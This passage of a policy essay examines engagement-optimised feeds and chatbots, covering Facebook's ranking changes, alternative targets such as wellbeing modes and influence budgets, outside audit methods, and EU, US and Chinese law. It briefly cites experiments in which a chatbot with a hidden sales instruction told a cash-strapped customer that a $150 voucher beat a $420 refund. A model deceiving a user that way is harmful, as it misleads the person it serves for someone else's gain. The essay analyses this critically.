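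The change worked when measured against its own target. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. In surveys that summer, however, many users said their feeds had got worse. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative.

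Staff identified a part of the formula they could change. It boosted posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health content limited the spread of false information, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. An employee then proposed extending it to other content. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." A correction to the ranking could therefore be rejected for lowering the metric that the ranking was designed to raise. In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests of a ranking that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

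The evidence is limited because journalists chose which memos to quote, the parties were describing their own behaviour, and no experiment in the account separates the ranking's effect on politics from other causes. Some of the effects were good, as users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful. Facebook replied that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades, and Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* quotes the company's claim that engaging with friends and family is better for people than the alternative. Both points may be true, but neither explains why Facebook would extend a fix that had worked for health content only if it did not harm MSI.

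Other cases are similar. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) reports that senior executives largely shelved earlier research on division, and that the policy chief, Joel Kaplan, called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic". In 2020 Meta also ran a study in which people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Court filings described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) allege that the company ended the project instead of publishing the result. TechSpot reports that Meta doubted the study's validity and thought bad press about social media had influenced the answers. The objection is reasonable, because participants knew they had left Facebook, but it was a reason to run a better study.

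Inaction can also cost money. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states over teenagers' addiction to its platforms, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The harm in that case was different, but a forecast of only the next quarter's engagement will leave out such costs.

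Someone who isn't responsible for meeting the target metric should have the power to stop a launch. If a senior manager overrules that person, the company can require written reasons and show them to its board or an auditor.

### Replacing engagement

A company could also change the target instead of adding limits to it. The simplest alternative is to rank by what people say they want, but survey answers are sparse. If 10 million users each see 200 posts a day and 1 per cent of them answer one question, the platform gets one answer for every 20,000 impressions, so it has to train a model to predict the rest. That prediction is another proxy. Publishers can urge their followers to give good ratings, and people may ask for serious news and then ignore it. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, ranking by stated preferences also removed many posts from political opponents.

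Platforms fear that such a change would reduce revenue. The YouTube and Facebook cases suggest that better content can pay off after months or years, but a company that judges every change after two weeks will miss the benefit.

A platform can also rank posts by approval across a divide. Suppose 80 per cent of left-wing and 10 per cent of right-wing users approve of post A, while 40 per cent of each group approve of post B. If the groups are the same size, A ranks higher on average approval, 45 per cent to 40. If the system scores each post by its approval in the less favourable group, B ranks higher, 40 per cent to 10. This second method removes the reward for pleasing one side by attacking the other. It could also bury an accurate report that one side dislikes, or a minority's complaint about the majority. Someone has to decide which divides count, and the platform needs to estimate each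 user's side. One algorithm in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge worked this way, but the clearest evidence from the challenge is for all five algorithms together.

Kaplan's charge of paternalism applies to any objective a company picks for its users. Letting people choose their own feeds partly avoids this charge. Most such proposals need the platform's help, but *AgentRecommender* (2026) presents an AI agent that builds a feed for the user on top of the official one without that help. People may choose feeds that flatter their views, and many will never choose at all, so the default feed still needs oversight. Most participants in the experiment on X had been using the ranked feed, whether from preference or habit, although a chronological one was available.

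### Wellbeing targets and influence budgets

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that chatbot companies offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term wellbeing. Companies would ask users days or weeks later about outcomes such as regret or progress towards a goal. Users would decide whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them, and could overrule its advice. Companies would disclose what each mode optimises and repeat the same tests after every major update.

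Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores single replies for qualities that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. The second uses a model trained to predict outcomes from part of a conversation. The third compares whole conversations by their later results, for example by preferring those that led to less regret. The less demanding signals are again proxies, and the more demanding ones depend on people who agree to answer follow-up questions, who may differ from those who don't.

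They concede that follow-ups are noisy and could become intrusive, and that even an optional mode can steer people through its labels and defaults. They answer that current systems optimise for engagement and already have long-term effects on people's lives, which nobody audits. This is a good argument for measuring wellbeing but a weaker one for training on it, because a model could learn to make users report less regret. An optional mode may also miss the people who most need it, since someone who enjoys constant agreement has little reason to switch it on.

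Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose to limit influence directly. Their "influence budget" compares a user's expected preferences with the system to those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. If gap(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the system has to satisfy two conditions:

gap(1) + gap(2) + … + gap(T) ≤ B

gap(t) ≤ δ at every time t

B is the total budget and δ is the cap on each step. Suppose that, in the town that plans to close a street to cars, support among a feed's users moves away from support in the holdout by 5, 10, 15 and 20 points over four weeks. With B = 40 and δ = 12, the feed exceeds the cap in the third week, at 15 points, and the budget in the fourth, when the sum reaches 50.

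Under the formula, a single lasting shift of 5 points uses up the budget in eight weeks, although nothing changes after the first week. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, so it allows a user to move 11 points whether that takes a night or a year. The formula also compares expected values, so if an overseer applied it to a population's average, a feed that moved half its users up by 20 points and the other half down by 20 would use none of the budget.

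An influence budget also doesn't distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation. Kanwal and Tran handle factual errors with a separate constraint. For education, where a system is supposed to change people, they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline. They leave open how to measure preferences and how large the budget should be. For now, an overseer could use the gap between users and a holdout group as a warning to investigate, without treating every breach of the budget as harm.

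### Checks from outside

People outside the company can check part of this without its help.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | What volunteers see, and how a randomised change to the feed affects them | Phone apps, and how publishers would respond to a new ranking |
| Test accounts | How a feed or chatbot responds to a chosen profile or behaviour | What real users see and how it affects them |
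| Data donation | Long records of volunteers' use, including on phones | Anything the record leaves out, and people who don't volunteer |

Of these methods, only a browser extension that reorders posts lets researchers measure effects on people, because they can randomly assign volunteers to different versions. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did this for six months but lost many volunteers early on. An extension also has to read everything on the page, including what the volunteer's friends have written, so researchers need to discard most of what it collects.

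An auditor can use test accounts to change one thing at a time. Two new accounts might watch the same videos, except that one lingers on those about dieting. If its feed fills with dieting videos, the ranking has responded to the lingering. The auditor needs many such pairs, because even identical accounts receive somewhat different feeds by chance. The matched customer messages in the study by Jiang, Li and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbots. However, a script running a test account doesn't get bored, anxious or tired, so its feed may drift in a way no person's would. Platforms may also detect test accounts and close them or treat them differently.

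In data donation, users download their own records or take screenshots and pass them on. These records can go back years, to before anyone suspected a problem. They can be very detailed, but the donors can be very unusual, as with the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed. Records from feeds are often less complete, since a platform may list the posts a user liked but not the ones they scrolled past.

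An auditor can look for a pattern with test accounts, check donated data to see whether real users encounter it, and then measure its effect with an extension. None of these methods reveals the reward, the guardrails or the results of internal tests. Outsiders learn those only if the company publishes them, an employee leaks them or the law requires disclosure.

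## What the law requires and what it reaches

European Union law requires some of this disclosure. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The EU's AI Act covers chatbots too, but it bans only seriously harmful manipulation and requires human oversight only of systems it classes as high-risk. In the United States, most limits on feeds come from juries, state attorneys general and state legislatures.

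### What the Digital Services Act requires

| Article | What a very large platform must do | Level of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Let users appeal against moderation decisions, and not leave the appeals to software alone | Items |
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of its recommender systems | Objective |
| 34 and 35 | Assess systemic risks at least once a year and take effective measures against them | Objective and outcomes |
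| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | All three |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't use profiling | Objective |
| 40 | Give regulators and approved researchers access to data | Outcomes |

Under Article 34, the platform must consider how its recommender system contributes to risks that include harm to elections, minors and mental wellbeing. It must also assess new features before launch if they are likely to have a critical impact on these risks. A platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year is the first to decide which of them qualify. Article 8 rules out a general duty to monitor what users post.

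The feed without profiling doesn't have to be the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to respect Dutch users' choice of such a feed, because Facebook and Instagram had been switching people back to the profiled one.

Under Article 40, approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks. The Commission's detailed rules, in force since 29 October 2025, include A/B test results as an example of such data. Researchers could therefore see the results of a platform's own tests, but they can't make it run a new one.

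### TikTok's rabbit holes

A "rabbit hole" is a run of similar recommendations that narrows what a user sees. In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok acknowledges that repeated videos on one theme can harm wellbeing even when each video follows the rules. Its main safeguard, called dispersion, is meant to break up such runs. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the assessment doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates. TikTok supports its rating of the remaining risk with figures on the removal of rule-breaking videos. Dispersion applies to videos that stay up, so those figures don't measure whether users still get repeated videos on one theme.

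On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed both to assess this risk properly and to reduce it. Officials called it the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. One official said the investigators had enough information without the exact algorithm, which supports Narayanan's view that code is a poor guide to a feed's effects.

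The Commission considers dispersion ineffective. It also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. It wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for instead of signals such as viewing time. That might reduce the rabbit-hole effect, but the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues suggests that users might also see fewer opposing political views.

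TikTok rejects the European Commission's findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). TikTok can examine the evidence and challenge it before any final decision. The public can't fully judge the dispute, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

Martin also recounts the case of Chase Nasca, who took his own life in 2022, aged 16, after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, he was in a holdout, a control group of about 10 per cent of users from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. Testing such a safeguard requires a control group, but a far smaller one would do. A tenth of TikTok's users in the EU alone would be about 19 million people, and 78,000 are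 enough to detect a very small effect. A company that withholds a safety feature also needs a rule for ending the test early and a good reason to include children.

### Enforcement of the DSA

| Date | Company | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Meta and TikTok | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary finding |
| December 2025 | X | Verification badges, advertising archive and researchers' access to data | Fine of €120 million |
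| December 2025 | TikTok | Advertising archive | Binding commitments |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook | Preliminary finding |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Rabbit holes | Preliminary finding |

The transparency cases produced results first, perhaps because a regulator can check fairly easily whether an advertising archive works. In a design case, the regulator has to show that the feature creates a risk and that the platform's safeguards don't reduce that risk enough.

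The possible fines are much larger than the one X received. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, notes that TikTok could be fined up to 6 per cent of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025. On that figure, the maximum would be about $11 billion. The Commission also objected to Meta's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026). Meta must change key features or face a fine that could reach billions of euros, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026).

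### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation covers an AI system only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
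3. As a result, people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A feed might show a 15-year-old forty dieting videos in one evening because she watches them to the end. By comparison, a chatbot in experiments by Jiang, Li and colleagues told a customer short of money that a $150 voucher was better than a $420 refund.

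| Condition | Dieting feed | Refund chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Doubtful, since each video may be honest and nobody planned the sequence | Met, since it presents the worse option as the better one |
| Impaired decision | Hard to show, since she can see what she is watching but not why it keeps coming | Probably met, since the customer doesn't know about the sales instruction |
| Different decision | Requires a comparison with another feed | Requires a comparison with a chatbot that has no sales instruction |
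| Significant harm | Met if the feed is likely to contribute to an eating disorder | Doubtful, since the loss is $270 |

The main obstacle to a case against the feed is the technique, while for the chatbot it is the size of the harm. Under the Act's recitals (its explanatory introduction), small harms that accumulate can count, so the case would be stronger if the chatbot repeatedly misled the same customer.

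Article 5 also bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban doesn't require a deceptive technique, which makes it easier to apply to the case of the 15-year-old. A regulator would still have to show that the feed exploits her age, even though it may treat adults the same way. The recitals give extreme poverty as an example of economic vulnerability, so a customer who is merely short of money might not qualify.

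A regulator doesn't have to prove that the company intended the harm. But it's arguable whether the word "purposefully" covers a technique that no person chose and the system found by optimising. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 lean towards including techniques that a system has picked up in training, but they aren't binding, and a court could disagree.

Small effects on many people are also hard to fit into these conditions. The experiment on X found an average shift of 0.12 standard deviations in political opinions, but that average doesn't identify the people who changed their minds, and nobody could call the change a significant harm without taking a political side.

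### Human oversight and election systems

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The Act doesn't require them to approve every output.

The high-risk list in Annex III includes systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, not its effect. A chatbot that a party sets up to win votes would be high-risk. A general-purpose chatbot would not, even if it turned out to be very persuasive, unless somebody adapted it for campaigning. Whoever adapted it would then take on the developer's duties. Software that plans canvassers' routes is exempt because voters never see its output.

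A feed ranked for engagement also falls outside the category, even if it affects political opinions. The European Parliament wanted to include the recommender systems of very large platforms, but the final Act left them out. The DSA still requires these platforms to assess the risks their feeds pose to elections.

An amending regulation also delayed the rules for Annex III systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. It was published on 24 July, nine days before that deadline (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027. France will therefore hold its spring 2027 presidential election before Article 14 applies to campaign chatbots. From 2 December 2026, the regulation also adds two bans on sexual imagery to Article 5. The bans on manipulation and exploitation have remained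 in force throughout.

### Trials and settlements in the United States

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman through addictive design and awarded $6 million. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Both companies have appealed, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

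A New Mexico jury awarded $375 million after finding that Meta had hidden the extent of the mental health harms its apps caused. On 6 August a judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that the judge also required better age checks but declined to order changes to Meta's algorithms. He found that such an order could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

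Meta agreed to some changes to its feeds in the August settlement with the states. The settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion, but *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that about $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap taking on similar obligations. The California Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), lists a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Teenagers can also choose a feed without personalisation. Parents can make that feed the default, according to the privacy group EPIC.

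The settlement doesn't restrict endless scrolling. It gives an independent auditor access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. The auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. Bansal and Hendrix quote Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, who expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then be unlikely to see the data.

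Some states regulate feeds. California's Senate Bill 976, passed in 2024, prohibits platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers most feeds that select posts using data about the user. Until 2027 the law protects only users the platform knows to be minors, but after that platforms must take steps to find out whether a user is one. A federal appeals court upheld most of the law in September 2025 against a challenge by NetChoice, a trade association. Meta (2025) filed its own suit against the state's attorney general that November. New York's similar law, also passed in 2024, takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules.

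### China's rules

China has regulated the design of feeds since March 2022. Its rules on recommendation algorithms prohibit models that induce addiction or excessive spending, and require companies to regularly review their algorithms and the results. Platforms must let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels the platform has attached to them. Providers whose services can shape public opinion must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

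Many of these duties resemble the DSA's, but China's rules also require platforms to promote "mainstream values". Platforms must have people intervene in what appears in prominent places, such as home pages and lists of popular searches, and must show approved content there. A few editors can manage this because a list of popular searches has only a few dozen entries. The rules show how a government can use control over ranking to steer political speech. The fines they set, however, reach only 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000.

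In December 2025 the regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. The draft bars developers from aiming to replace users' social lives, control their minds or make them dependent. Developers must assess users' emotions and dependence, remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over when a user says they plan to kill or harm themselves. The ban on certain aims is a form of oversight of objectives. The duty to assess dependence concerns outcomes, but it also gives the company a record of which users are most dependent, which is the information a system would need to exploit them.

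### What the EU has proposed

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the act would prohibit social media and video platforms from encouraging compulsive use by minors, for example through autoplay or endless feeds without meaningful breaks. It would also cover games, AI companions and general chatbots. Its protections would apply unless the company had established that a user was over 18. Martin reports that the proposal would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. A platform could get around the word "solely" by adding one survey question to its formula and giving the answer a tiny weight.

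The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, would protect adults as well. The DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new Act's ban would apply to every trader with an online interface and carry fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

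Traders would not be allowed to use profiling to target advertisements at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, or to base targeting on sensitive data such as health records. The Commission had considered a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but left it out of the article on advertising. A shop that showed frightening advertisements to anxious adults would therefore break that article only if it used sensitive data, though the general rules on unfair practices might still apply.

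In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposal, which also regulates addictive design, but want parts of the text clarified or improved. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on either proposal.

### The dispute over design and outcome duties

Supporters of these duties argue that a rule about single items can't address a harm caused by repetition. Isola would judge a safeguard by whether it reduces how often, and for how long, users receive harmful sequences. Bansal and Hendrix report that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child-safety leader who testified against the company, wants independent measurements of the harm young people experience. Such duties also leave every video online, so in principle they restrict speech less than removal does.

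Opponents reply that a company can't know in advance what "reasonable, proportionate and effective" means. The objection is partly valid in the TikTok case. If forty dieting videos in an evening are too many, a platform needs to know whether ten are acceptable, but the DSA sets no limit. A regulator could set one, but the right limit probably differs between a healthy adult and a teenager with an eating disorder. The regulator could instead require the company to set a limit, test it against a control group and publish the result.

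Proof is difficult for both sides. Teenagers who are already unhappy may look for sad videos, so a link between the videos and unhappiness doesn't show that the feed caused it. Experiments can separate these two explanations, but the platform controls the best ones. The DSA eases this problem by requiring platforms to assess and reduce risks, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that a feed injured a particular person, which is what the jury had to decide in the Los Angeles trial.

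The free-expression objection is strongest where a regulator picks which topics to limit. A run of videos about depression may harm one teenager but help another feel less alone. If a platform faces a fine for showing too many, it may make them hard for anyone to find. The DSA partly accounts for this danger by also requiring platforms to assess risks to freedom of expression.

In the United States, the objection depends on whether ranking is speech. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. It left open the case of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. X's feed falls in between, since it combines predictions of behaviour with rules written by people at X. Platforms also take a risk in calling their recommendations speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals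 court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech and concluded that Section 230 therefore didn't protect them.

Rules that ignore the subject of a post are easier to defend. A block on overnight use or a right to switch off autoplay applies equally to a chess video and a dieting video. They are also easy to check, but they are blunt. An overnight block doesn't change what a teenager sees at 8 p.m.

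### Duties that assume human review

Some legal duties depend on people reviewing individual cases. Under Article 20 of the DSA, qualified staff must supervise decisions on appeals. Users have appealed against 165 million decisions. If those appeals were spread over two years and each took two minutes, platforms would need about 2,100 full-time reviewers. At ten minutes each, long enough to read the context of an insult, they would need about 10,400. TikTok and Meta together reported about 9,600 moderators for the EU, who also have other work. On these figures, platforms could have a person check each appeal quickly but not consider it carefully.

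Meta's settlement requires it to answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Facebook's staff took a median of 9.2 hours to handle users' notices of illegal content in the EU. Unless Meta hires many more people, software will have to write most of the answers. The announced terms don't specify whether a person must write them.

Article 14 would be most demanding if regulators read it as requiring a person to follow each conversation. Suppose a party's chatbot talks to a million voters for ten minutes each. Following every conversation would take about 167,000 hours, as long as having canvassers hold the conversations themselves. Reading a random sample of 3,000 would take 500 hours. If overseers found a serious fault in the sample, they could use their power under Article 14 to stop the system, but by then the chatbot might have spoken to most of the voters.
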